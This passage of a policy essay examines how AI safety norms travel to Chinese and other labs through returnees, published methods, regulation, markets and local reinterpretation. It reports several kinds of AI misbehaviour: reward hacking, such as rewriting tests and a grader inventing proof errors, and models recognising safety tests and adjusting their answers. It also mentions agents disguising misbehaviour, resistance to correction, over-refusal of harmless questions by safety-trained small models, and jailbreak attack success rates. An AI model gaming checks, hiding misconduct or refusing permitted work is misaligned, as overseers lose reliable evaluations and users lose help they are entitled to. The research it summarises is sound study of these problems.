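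The evidence on researchers themselves supports the view less. Solomon, Antes and colleagues (2024), in *Seeking help as a strategy for ethical and professional decision-making in research*, describe an earlier study of researchers working in the United States. Those born abroad were worse than those born there at predicting how seriously research integrity officers would take various breaches, so working in the country had not closed the gap. Solomon and colleagues then surveyed 300 biomedical researchers at one American institution and interviewed 66 of them about hypothetical dilemmas. Those born in East Asia and those born in the United States gave mostly similar answers, but the East Asian group was more reluctant to involve someone in authority and preferred to get help without damaging anyone's reputation. We can't tell how much of the similarity came from working in America, because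 the study had no comparison group of researchers who had stayed in East Asia.

Training may also come too late to change much. For *How do researchers acquire and develop notions of research integrity*, Satalkar and Shaw (2019) interviewed 33 researchers in Switzerland and found that their earliest ideas of honesty and fairness came from family, school and team sports. Hofmann, Thoresen and Holm (2023) followed medical doctoral students in Oslo for *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter* and concluded that such attitudes and behaviors are hard to change. But these findings are about general honesty. Researchers don't learn AI safety practices such as red-teaming from their families, so their first job could easily matter more for safety norms than for honesty.

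### How much contact is enough

The argument also assumes that training at home reduces contact enough to matter. Most of the laser transfers needed only visits and calls. Many of DeepSeek's authors, including most of those who worked on all of its main papers, seem to have had at least that much exposure, and even a year abroad is ample time to learn details such as where a laser's capacitor goes. New Chinese travel restrictions could change this, since they reduce short trips as well as long stays.

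Returnees may also pass on what they know to colleagues who never left. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford summary of a 2026 working paper on chemistry, physics and the life sciences, reports that local scientists produced more highly cited work after first collaborating with a returnee. At a typical institution, one extra returnee was associated with a gain of about 17% even among scientists who had never worked with one. That effect is suspiciously large for one person, and improving departments probably attract returnees, although the researchers adjusted for each institution's existing strength. If safety habits spread in a similar way, a few people who have practised them elsewhere might be enough for a lab to adopt them.

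For that reason it makes more sense to compare groups than individuals. If the view is right, groups led by returnees and home-trained groups will cite the same red-teaming papers, but the returnees' groups should test for longer before a release, find more failures that are not on any published list, and hold models back more often when the results are bad. If home-trained groups with similar resources do these things just as often, the view is wrong, at least for AI safety.

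The He Jiankui case means the prediction should be limited to returnees who worked among people who practised the norm. Moonshot AI's founder has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, while DeepSeek's founder studied in China, so a crude version of the prediction would be that Moonshot tests its models more carefully. Under the refined version, there would be a difference only if Moonshot's leaders spent part of their time abroad alongside people who did safety work. Affiliation records can show that somebody was at Carnegie Mellon, but they rarely show whom that person worked with.

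## The view that open papers, code and essays are enough

Collins's laser builders had to visit and telephone one another because the papers left out important details. AI researchers tend to publish more, posting papers online in English, often with the code, the training data and a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method). Chinese summaries of important work can appear within a day. On this view, a researcher who has never left Hangzhou reads the same safety work as one in San Francisco and can run the same tests that evening, so training at home makes little difference.

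Benchmarks might also make labs feel some of the obligation that a norm needs. Once papers about new models routinely compare safety scores, customers and other researchers can ask why a lab left them out. That pressure is probably weaker than a colleague's disapproval, because each lab chooses which scores to publish.

### Chinese coverage of Western essays

The most detailed evidence on how safety ideas spread through writing comes from Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who studied Chinese online media during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

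*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from developing superintelligence. It drew only six Chinese articles. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a huge American programme to stay ahead, drew 13, some of them a year later, when his hedge fund's returns made news. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about a race between the United States and China, drew more than 20. So did *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out.

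Most of the Chinese pieces had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each had over a million readers in total, and that each of the others had hundreds of thousands.

Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on what the essay said. Such coverage is not evidence that writers or readers agreed with the essays, though Duff describes it as sympathetic. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities", and AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* left out every event involving China. Duff thinks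 writers and editors probably made these changes themselves, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some sources discussed the rivalry openly.

Chinese coverage of AI 2027 mostly kept the report's warnings about losing control of AI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of nine pieces from April 2025, does, however, describe a subtitled interview with two of the scenario's authors that stopped before the sections on China and misalignment. Several pieces gave the report's length as 76 pages when it has 71, so their writers probably copied from one another. The only full Chinese translation had 105 views, while a forum thread had more than 155,000. Participants in the thread seemed to have read the English original. Some took the forecast seriously, and others dismissed it as half science fiction or as propaganda against China.

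These studies measure knowing, in the sense used earlier. They suggest that a Chinese engineer who wants to know what worries people at Anthropic can easily find out. But a view shows only that someone clicked, and that person may be an investor or a student. Duff suggests that the coverage may influence staff at leading Chinese AI companies, but he did not survey them. Neither study can show whether anyone tested a model differently after reading an essay.

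### Rebuilding a safety method from its description

A written method can spread a practice further than an essay can, because readers can try it. For example, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to apply written safety rules. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still treats it as a prominent example of safety training through reasoning.

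OpenAI's engineers start with a model trained only to be helpful. They show it a risky request with the relevant safety rules, and it writes reasoning that refers to those rules, followed by an answer. The engineers then delete the rules from the record and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. A second model with access to the rules then scores new answers, and further training favours those that score well.

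Anyone can learn this sequence from the description, including the step of deleting the rules, but outsiders still lack OpenAI's internal policies, its collection of risky requests and its scoring model. Two groups published their own versions in April 2025, about four months after OpenAI's announcement. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese company RealAI and two other Chinese universities. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) came mostly from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The table shows what each group used in place of OpenAI's materials.

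| Ingredient | OpenAI | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rules | Internal policies | One instruction to refuse clear violations | Eight policies, adapted from companies' published rules |
| Risky requests | Internal collection | Two public datasets | 18 public sources |
| Model that wrote the reasoning | OpenAI's own | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Filter | Scoring model that can read the policies | Kept 15,000 examples with explicit refusals | Used GPT-4o's scores, then cut for variety to 1,000 examples |
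| Final training with a scoring model | Yes | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues first tried giving DeepSeek-R1 written policies, as OpenAI had done with its model. But R1's reasoning sometimes placed a dangerous request in a less restricted category, and R1 answered it. So they used a much simpler instruction and only requests that were plainly unacceptable. Collins's builders learned this kind of detail on visits, but Zhang and colleagues found it by running the method, and anyone can now read about it.

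The harmfulness score of their largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, fell from 0.25 to zero (on a scale from 0 to 1) on StrongREJECT, a public set of malicious requests. It fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites requests to get past safeguards. The model's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness barely changed.

The models also began refusing harmless questions. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that were fully answered fell from 94% to 79% for the 32-billion-parameter version, and from 90% to under 10% for the 7-billion version. One of the models refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" Zhang and colleagues call this increase in refusals slight, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the smaller models. They suspect the cause was a lack of harmless questions in their training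 data. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its method made its models better both at refusing dangerous requests and at answering innocent ones. The Chinese group reproduced the refusals without the judgement about when to refuse, although its models were small and it skipped the last stage of training.

The Californian group had many of the same difficulties. Wang and colleagues complain that earlier work provided no concrete policies or datasets, and that OpenAI's version relied on proprietary data and expensive training. They wrote their own policies after reading the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in only 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. Across the five models they trained, safety scores rose by an average of 40% and reasoning scores fell by about 1%.

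The researchers worked in California and had one colleague at Google, but this did not give them access to OpenAI's policies or data. In this case, being inside OpenAI mattered more than being in a particular country, as we would expect if the view were right. However, this compares only two papers, and they list where people worked, not where they trained. Neither paper shows that a company used the method before releasing a model.

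### What DeepSeek took from published tests

Among companies, DeepSeek is a more informative case because so many of its authors have no recorded affiliation outside China. The safety supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports results on six public benchmarks, including attack data that Anthropic collected from its own red-teaming. DeepSeek took four sets of scores from a Stanford leaderboard and ran the other two tests itself, including HarmBench, an American collection of harmful requests. Its researchers found HarmBench's grading model unreliable and replaced it with a stronger one. They would probably have missed the problem if they had only been copying a procedure.

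They also built their own test, with 20 Chinese questions in each of 28 risk categories and an English translation of each, for a total of 1,120. They later extended it to 50 languages and combined its questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Without DeepSeek's external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak questions, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o. With the filter, R1's rate was 4.3%. The unfiltered rate matters because R1 has open weights, so anyone can run the model without the filter.

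DeepSeek had clearly learned the methods, but it may not have adopted the norm of testing before release. R1 came out in January 2025 and DeepSeek copied the leaderboard scores in April, so at least that part of the assessment came after the release.

### Benchmarks that crossed borders

Korean researchers have adapted an American benchmark, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), with unusual care. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. It describes two people from different social groups, without enough information to tell which of them did something bad, and then asks which one did. The right answer is "unknown", but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype.

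*KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a project of the Korean university KAIST and the internet company Naver, adapted these questions for Korea as well as translating them. Four native Koreans sorted the questions into ones to keep, change or drop. They dropped one about Americans' obsession with guns. They kept one about old people struggling with technology, but moved the scene from Walmart to the Korean chain E-Mart. Where a stereotype existed in Korea but applied to different people, they changed the group. For example, BBQ links drug use with poverty, while Koreans link it with wealth.

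Jin and colleagues also added home region, family structure, political orientation and education as categories that matter in Korea. They then asked 100 South Koreans about each stereotype and removed any that fewer than half recognised. The original BBQ had no such survey, so the Korean version is more rigorous in this respect.

India's IT ministry did something similar in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which runs on free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute and adds caste and region to its version of BBQ. It also tests whether models help people cheat Aadhaar, the national identity system, or commit fraud through the country's payment network. Five models scored between 20% and 100% on these fraud tests. In China, *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) translates an English set of dangerous questions, adds local topics and aligns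 the set with Chinese rules on AI-generated content. Whether such changes alter the norm itself bears on the view that local actors reshape norms on arrival.

Testing a model's safety only in English can give misleading results. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of one of Meta's Llama models on 75 HarmBench requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 translated versions in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A team in Delhi that ran only the English version would have missed this. But the experiment needed only a public benchmark, a downloadable model and machine translation, so the same team could have found the problem without any foreign contact.

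Some datasets have also travelled in the other direction, from China to Western teams that use them to make models safer. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a Peking University collection of questions and answers that people had labelled by type of harm. *ThinkGuard* (2025) used this collection as the main training source for a filter built on Meta's Llama Guard. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the American games company Roblox tested its own filter on BeaverTails and another Peking University dataset. Wang and colleagues in California also drew on BeaverTails for the risky requests in their version of OpenAI's method.

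### What the labs leave out

The main objection is that frontier labs do more safety work than they publish. OpenAI described its training method but not everything needed to repeat it. Labs also have good reasons to withhold their most effective attacks, since a working jailbreak is useful to criminals as well as testers. If most of the skill is in the unpublished work, open papers give outsiders a misleading sense of how safety work is done.

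Defenders of the view can point to system cards. OpenAI's card for its o1 model covers safety evaluations, external red-teaming and tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A reader in Seoul can learn what a leading lab tests and copy the list. Chinese institutions use such documents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy and research, the think tank CAICT referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's written frameworks when it encouraged 17 Chinese companies to share how they evaluate risks.

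This answers only part of the objection. A framework may list which results should trigger safeguards, but readers don't see staff argue about whether a borderline result counts. Labs publish system cards when they release models, so a model that a lab holds back usually has no card. Someone who learned only from system cards would study many launches and hardly any refusals to launch, although willingness to refuse is arguably the most important part of the norm.

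Chinese testers also withhold information. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT has usually published its safety results without naming the companies. CAICT's 2026 benchmark added deception and loss of control, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the listed risks.

If open texts are enough, home-trained teams should have working versions of a new safety method within months of its publication. They should use the same benchmarks as everyone else and do at least as well as returnees' teams with similar computing power. Any large gaps should be between people inside and outside the leading labs, wherever they trained. The view would be wrong if home-trained teams kept up on published tests but lagged behind comparable returnees' teams in finding new attacks or deciding to delay a launch, because they could not have learned those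 skills from a paper.

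## The view that law, markets and the models themselves decide

In China, a company cannot offer a chatbot to the public until regulators approve it, and approval depends on a safety test with a fixed pass mark. The same rule applies wherever a lab's researchers trained. On this view, labs do most of their safety work because regulators demand it, customers pay for it, or faults in their own models make it unavoidable. Researchers may get ideas from foreign colleagues or papers, but where they trained has little effect on what their lab does.

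A lab that tests only because officials will check the results is obeying a rule rather than holding a norm, and it may stop testing when the rule ends. But people can come to see a legal duty as part of doing the job properly. An engineer whose first task was preparing a government filing may later think worse of any company that launches without testing. Whether labs test where no rule requires it should show if they hold the norm or are only obeying the rule.

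### China's test before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require government approval before the launch of any public service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every chatbot. They exempt models that a company or university uses only internally. The company first assesses its own training data, model and safeguards. It sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials there check the documents, try the model themselves and pass the file to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public register and the company can launch.

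A technical document from February 2024 set the pass marks. It lists 31 risks in five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive, a fault that Zhang and colleagues found in their smaller models.

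A national standard with the same basic design took over in November 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* says that China's first national standards on AI security focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. A company could therefore pass without seriously testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, says that a substantial part of the CAC's tests covers safety as the Communist Party defines it.

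The models seem to reflect these priorities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. We would expect this if Moonshot prepared the model for a test that Chinese officials run in Chinese. Some of the censorship could also come from the training data, since censors have removed a lot from the Chinese internet. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, which the required test hardly covers.

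The test also applies to the deployed service, including its filters. A company could pass because of an external filter like the one DeepSeek built for R1, then release weights that anyone can run without the filter.

Chinese regulators widened the duties in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes rules issued in April that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they start. An earlier draft called for committees only "where conditions permit". In July a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy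 and trustworthiness. It will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the 2024 document. It will add automated fuzzing, which involves feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks and is closer to red-teaming than a fixed list of questions is.

### Europe and California

European and Californian law directs labs towards rarer and more extreme dangers. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

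| | China | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main risks | Forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of rights, unreliable answers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control |
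| Before release | Pass the question test and get approval | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and send the regulator a report | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Who sets the pass mark | The state | The developer, subject to the regulator's review | The developer, which must then follow its own published policy |

Engineers probably develop different habits under each law. Those preparing a Chinese filing learn to maintain a large set of questions and to balance refusals against useful answers. Those working under the European code have to look for unlisted dangers and explain to a regulator why the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests, but a large developer that publishes a policy and then ignores it faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to keep careful records, and perhaps also to make vague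 promises.

The European law applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, so a Chinese lab can come under it without opening an office there. But the compute thresholds leave gaps. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the law would not have automatically presumed that V3, the model underlying R1, was one.

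### What customers and shareholders pay for

Buyers reward some kinds of safety. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, claimed in its draft share-listing document that its GLM-4.5 model had the world's second-lowest hallucination rate in September 2025. Businesses dislike invented facts, so Zhipu has a commercial reason to reduce them. But an ordinary customer is much less likely to notice that a model will answer dangerous questions about viruses.

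Zhipu and MiniMax, a Shanghai company best known for AI companions, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* points out that their disclosures provided a new way to see how Chinese developers talk about safety. In its prospectus, Zhipu calls safety its first priority and warns that mishandled AI could have catastrophic results. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* interprets this as an attempt to stand out as the one major Chinese developer that cares about safety as foreigners understand it. Zhipu had earlier filed for a mainland listing but chose Hong Kong to attract more overseas investors, which may explain the emphasis on safety.

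Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the money it raised on model research and 10% each on its platform, its business partnerships and general expenses. The plan does not list safety separately, though some of the research money may pay for safety work.

Zhipu's customers also had little reason to ask for tests of extreme risks. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies and other public-sector clients supplied 43% of its revenue from models installed on customers' own machines. Such clients probably care more about privacy and Chinese content rules than about loss of control. Comparable work earned almost 18 million yuan in Malaysia and Singapore but only 860,000 yuan (about $123,000) in the United States. In the first half of 2026, however, 86.5% of Zhipu's revenue came from its open platform and paid online access to its models, up from 15.2% a year earlier. Its customers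 may now ask for different things, but the revenue figures can't show whether they do.

MiniMax reaches far more foreigners, with over 212 million users in more than 200 countries and regions. Its biggest earner is the companion app Talkie, known in China as Xingye. Its prospectus describes a future in which "everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them". ChinaTalk found that the prospectus included some acknowledgement that misuse could create legal risks for shareholders, but otherwise described emotional attachment to chatbots in positive terms. The average Talkie or Xingye customer spent about $5 in nine months, which leaves little money for careful moderation. MiniMax outsources its moderation work.

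Chinese regulators then imposed a limit that the market had not. Their rules on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. According to Concordia AI, the final version replaced a duty to have a human take over when a user seems suicidal with a looser duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI had expected regulators to remove requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale. So law and markets aren't fully separate pressures, since what companies can do at scale influences what regulators require.

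Share listings could make companies more or less careful about safety. Investors can punish a company whose model causes a scandal, and the company may face lawsuits if its prospectus hides a known danger. But MiniMax and Zhipu are seeking second listings on the mainland to help pay for computing power, model training and expansion abroad, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). A company that needs more capital to keep up with its rivals can't easily delay a launch for another month of testing.

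Open weights weaken the commercial case further. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, say it is uncertain whether Chinese companies can build a lasting business on models they give away. People who download a model for free don't fund its safety work, and they can remove the safeguards. But outsiders can also test an open model thoroughly and embarrass its maker. The government may eventually decide the matter. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing could introduce different rules for open models according to their risk.

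### Faults that recur from lab to lab

Labs in different countries train similar models in similar ways, so they run into similar faults and may find the same remedies without copying one another. Reward hacking is one such fault. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the score is a poor measure of what the developers want, the model learns to score well without doing what they want. A coding model that earns points when software tests pass might rewrite the tests.

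DeepSeek has published several defences against reward hacking. For R1's reasoning training, it scored answers with fixed rules, such as whether a mathematical result was correct or whether code ran, because a neural network acting as judge was too easy to fool. A later stage also used scores from a model of human preferences, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because DeepSeek had found that longer use encouraged reward hacking. In November 2025 it described a similar problem with a model that graded mathematical proofs. The grader could get the full reward by giving a proof the right score while inventing errors in it. DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the errors were real, and the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

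This discovery was not wholly independent, since American researchers had described reward hacking in a well-known 2016 paper and DeepSeek uses their term for it. But DeepSeek had a strong reason to fix the problem even if nobody there had read about AI safety, because reward hacking makes a model worse at mathematics.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is another fault that appeared in one country and then the other. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass every safety check and still be dangerous in use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behaviour became more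 common.

Chinese models began to recognize safety tests within months of American ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes an experiment by Neo Research, an AI safety evaluation lab in Singapore. Its founders used a test from Anthropic that puts models in fictional situations where their goals or continued operation are under threat. Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to levels approaching those of American models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives detection rates of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The Next Web also reports that the models adjusted their answers, but Chow describes only recognition, which is less alarming.

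In July 2026 the biology software company LatchBio found the same tendency in a newer Moonshot model. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 mentioned the test set-up in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, and sometimes reasoned about a grader that didn't exist. These figures can't be compared with Neo Research's because the tasks were different.

The timing fits the idea that similar training produces similar faults. Neo Research attributes the jump to a broad rise in the models' abilities, and Chinese researchers have found related problems. According to Concordia AI, a team at Fudan University observed that weaker AI agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misbehaviour as legitimate work. Some of the similarity could be inherited, however. Models learn from overlapping internet text, including a lot of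 writing about AI tests, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers.

Similar faults don't guarantee similar remedies, though. Reward hacking makes the product worse, so any competent lab will try to stop it. Evaluation awareness may improve a model's test scores, and a lab wouldn't lose customers by failing to look for it. It took a specialist safety lab, using an American company's test, to measure it in these Chinese models. Faults in the models can push labs towards remedies that make the models more useful, but only people who already care about safety will look for the others. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a similar split from its monitoring in May 2026, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

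### Labs that differ under one law

Chinese labs operate in the same country and have similar customers but behave differently, so outside pressure can't decide everything. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. GLM-5.2 still blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Chinese law can't explain why Zhipu did better than its Chinese rivals. Foreign training isn't an obvious explanation either, since Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, though some of its founders may have spent time abroad.

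Some norms have also spread before any law required them. Zhipu signed the voluntary commitments recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) describes similar promises by other Chinese companies. In the United States, leading labs were writing safety policies in 2023, two years before California's SB 53 required them. The norm shaped the law in that case, since SB 53 largely made an existing practice compulsory.

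More recent steps by Chinese labs are harder to classify. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had a new safety department and Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. China's filing rules don't appear to require any of these steps. But the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks by early September, and companies may have been preparing for rules they expected. Defenders of the view can always give that explanation, so counting every expected law as legal pressure would make the view almost impossible to refute.

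The view is easier to test if it predicts when labs will change their practice. If it is right, Moonshot, whose founder trained in the US, and DeepSeek, whose founder trained in China, would test for the same risks as long as they have the same legal duties and similar customers. If China adds biological weapons to its required test, both would begin serious biological testing at about that time, having done little before. MiniMax would restrict virtual partners for minors on Xingye when Chinese law requires it, but leave them available to minors on Talkie wherever foreign law permits. The view would be wrong if labs with the same duties and customers kept testing for different dangers, and the differences matched where their researchers had trained.

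## The view that norms are reshaped on arrival

Finnemore and Sikkink's stages describe how many states have accepted a norm and how quickly others follow. They are less useful for judging whether the last state to sign accepted the same norm as the first. Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, took up that problem in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). Finnemore and Sikkink do allow for domestic beliefs that filter a foreign norm, but Acharya thought that research on norms mostly cast foreigners as teachers and local people as pupils. He used the term localisation for the process in which local people keep the parts of a foreign idea that fit their beliefs, drop the rest, and attach what they keep to existing institutions.

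His main example comes from Southeast Asia. Around 1990, Australia and Canada proposed security arrangements for Asia modelled on a European process in which rival blocs exchanged military information and made promises about human rights. Southeast Asian governments held to the rule that neighbours don't interfere in one another's affairs, and they feared that a new body would sideline ASEAN, their regional association. Local think tanks reworked the proposal. They left out human rights and most of the formal machinery, kept the regular talks and put ASEAN in charge. The resulting ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994. When Thailand suggested in 1998 that members openly discuss one another's domestic problems, most of the others refused because this clashed with non-interference.

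Acharya therefore argues that a foreign norm does best when it resembles a local belief, strengthens an existing institution and has respected insiders to argue for it. The theory is based on two episodes in regional diplomacy, which are thin evidence for predictions about AI labs. But it suggests that home-trained researchers might adopt the whole vocabulary of AI safety and mean something else by it, a possibility mostly missing from the other views.

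### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for road safety, cybersecurity and national security. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, translates *anquan* as "cybersecurity" in its own name and as "safety" in the title of its main policy document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

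The breadth of the word *anquan* affects what counts as a safety problem. The risks that TC260 considers inherent in AI include models that invent facts, models that deceive their testers, and countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An American reader would probably call the last of these trade policy, but calling it an *anquan* problem is ordinary Chinese usage. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, also uses the word in its national security sense. In September 2026 he called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He had warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos endangered China's critical infrastructure.

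*Anquan* can also mean the security of the Communist Party's rule. China requires a test before a model's launch, and Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined sample questions for it that a key body in the drafting process had helped to write. Some test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Others present academic research or public art as possible extremism. Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed none and described the government as working hard to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

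Colville concludes that Western observers see a convergence on safety that doesn't exist. He points out that 10 of the 17 companies behind a Chinese safety pledge also contributed to the political test standards, as did two scientists who had co-written an international paper on AI safety. This overlap supports his reading less clearly than he suggests. It shows that the companies knew what officials meant by *anquan*, but also that people familiar with the foreign meaning helped write the standards. Acharya would call these people insiders, and they could be the ones who bring the foreign concern in.

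The language alone is weak evidence that norms are reshaped. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also cover both safety and security, and German engineers have no trouble telling an accident from an attack. A broad word mainly makes it easier to replace one concern with another unnoticed, especially in translation.

### Aligned with whose values

The Chinese word for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐), literally means lining things up. Speakers differ on whether a model should line up with its users' intentions, human values in general or state-approved values. These can conflict. If a user asks for Uyghur exchange programmes, a model that lists them follows the user's intentions but may violate official values, while a model that recites government policy follows official values but doesn't give the user what they asked for.

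Framework 3.0 uses "alignment" in both a technical and an official sense. TC260 warns that a model can't internalise safety rules if its training includes too little safety alignment, which is close to how OpenAI describes the problem. It also warns that false or biased training data can disturb how a model's values are aligned and even lead it to produce illegal content. Since Chinese law forbids much political speech, alignment in this second sense includes censorship.

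Chinese officials still use the foreign meaning too, however. In its 2025 safety report, the state think tank CAICT listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. CAICT cited Stanford's AI Index in that section and German research on jailbreaks elsewhere. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also counted "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk, meaning that a model might resist its developers' attempts to correct it. That concern isn't specific to socialist values.

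The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, avoided evaluating Xi Jinping but readily evaluated Donald Trump. Models made outside China also reflect political limits. HRIC describes a study of ten leading models, some of them not Chinese, by the Oversight Board that Meta set up. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. American labs may not have intended this, since models can pick up such caution from the text they train on.

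### Loss of control in official texts

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least 2024, but have given it different meanings and weight. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) sets out the main official statements. The table adds CAICT's report and Framework 3.0.

| Date | Source | Treatment of loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
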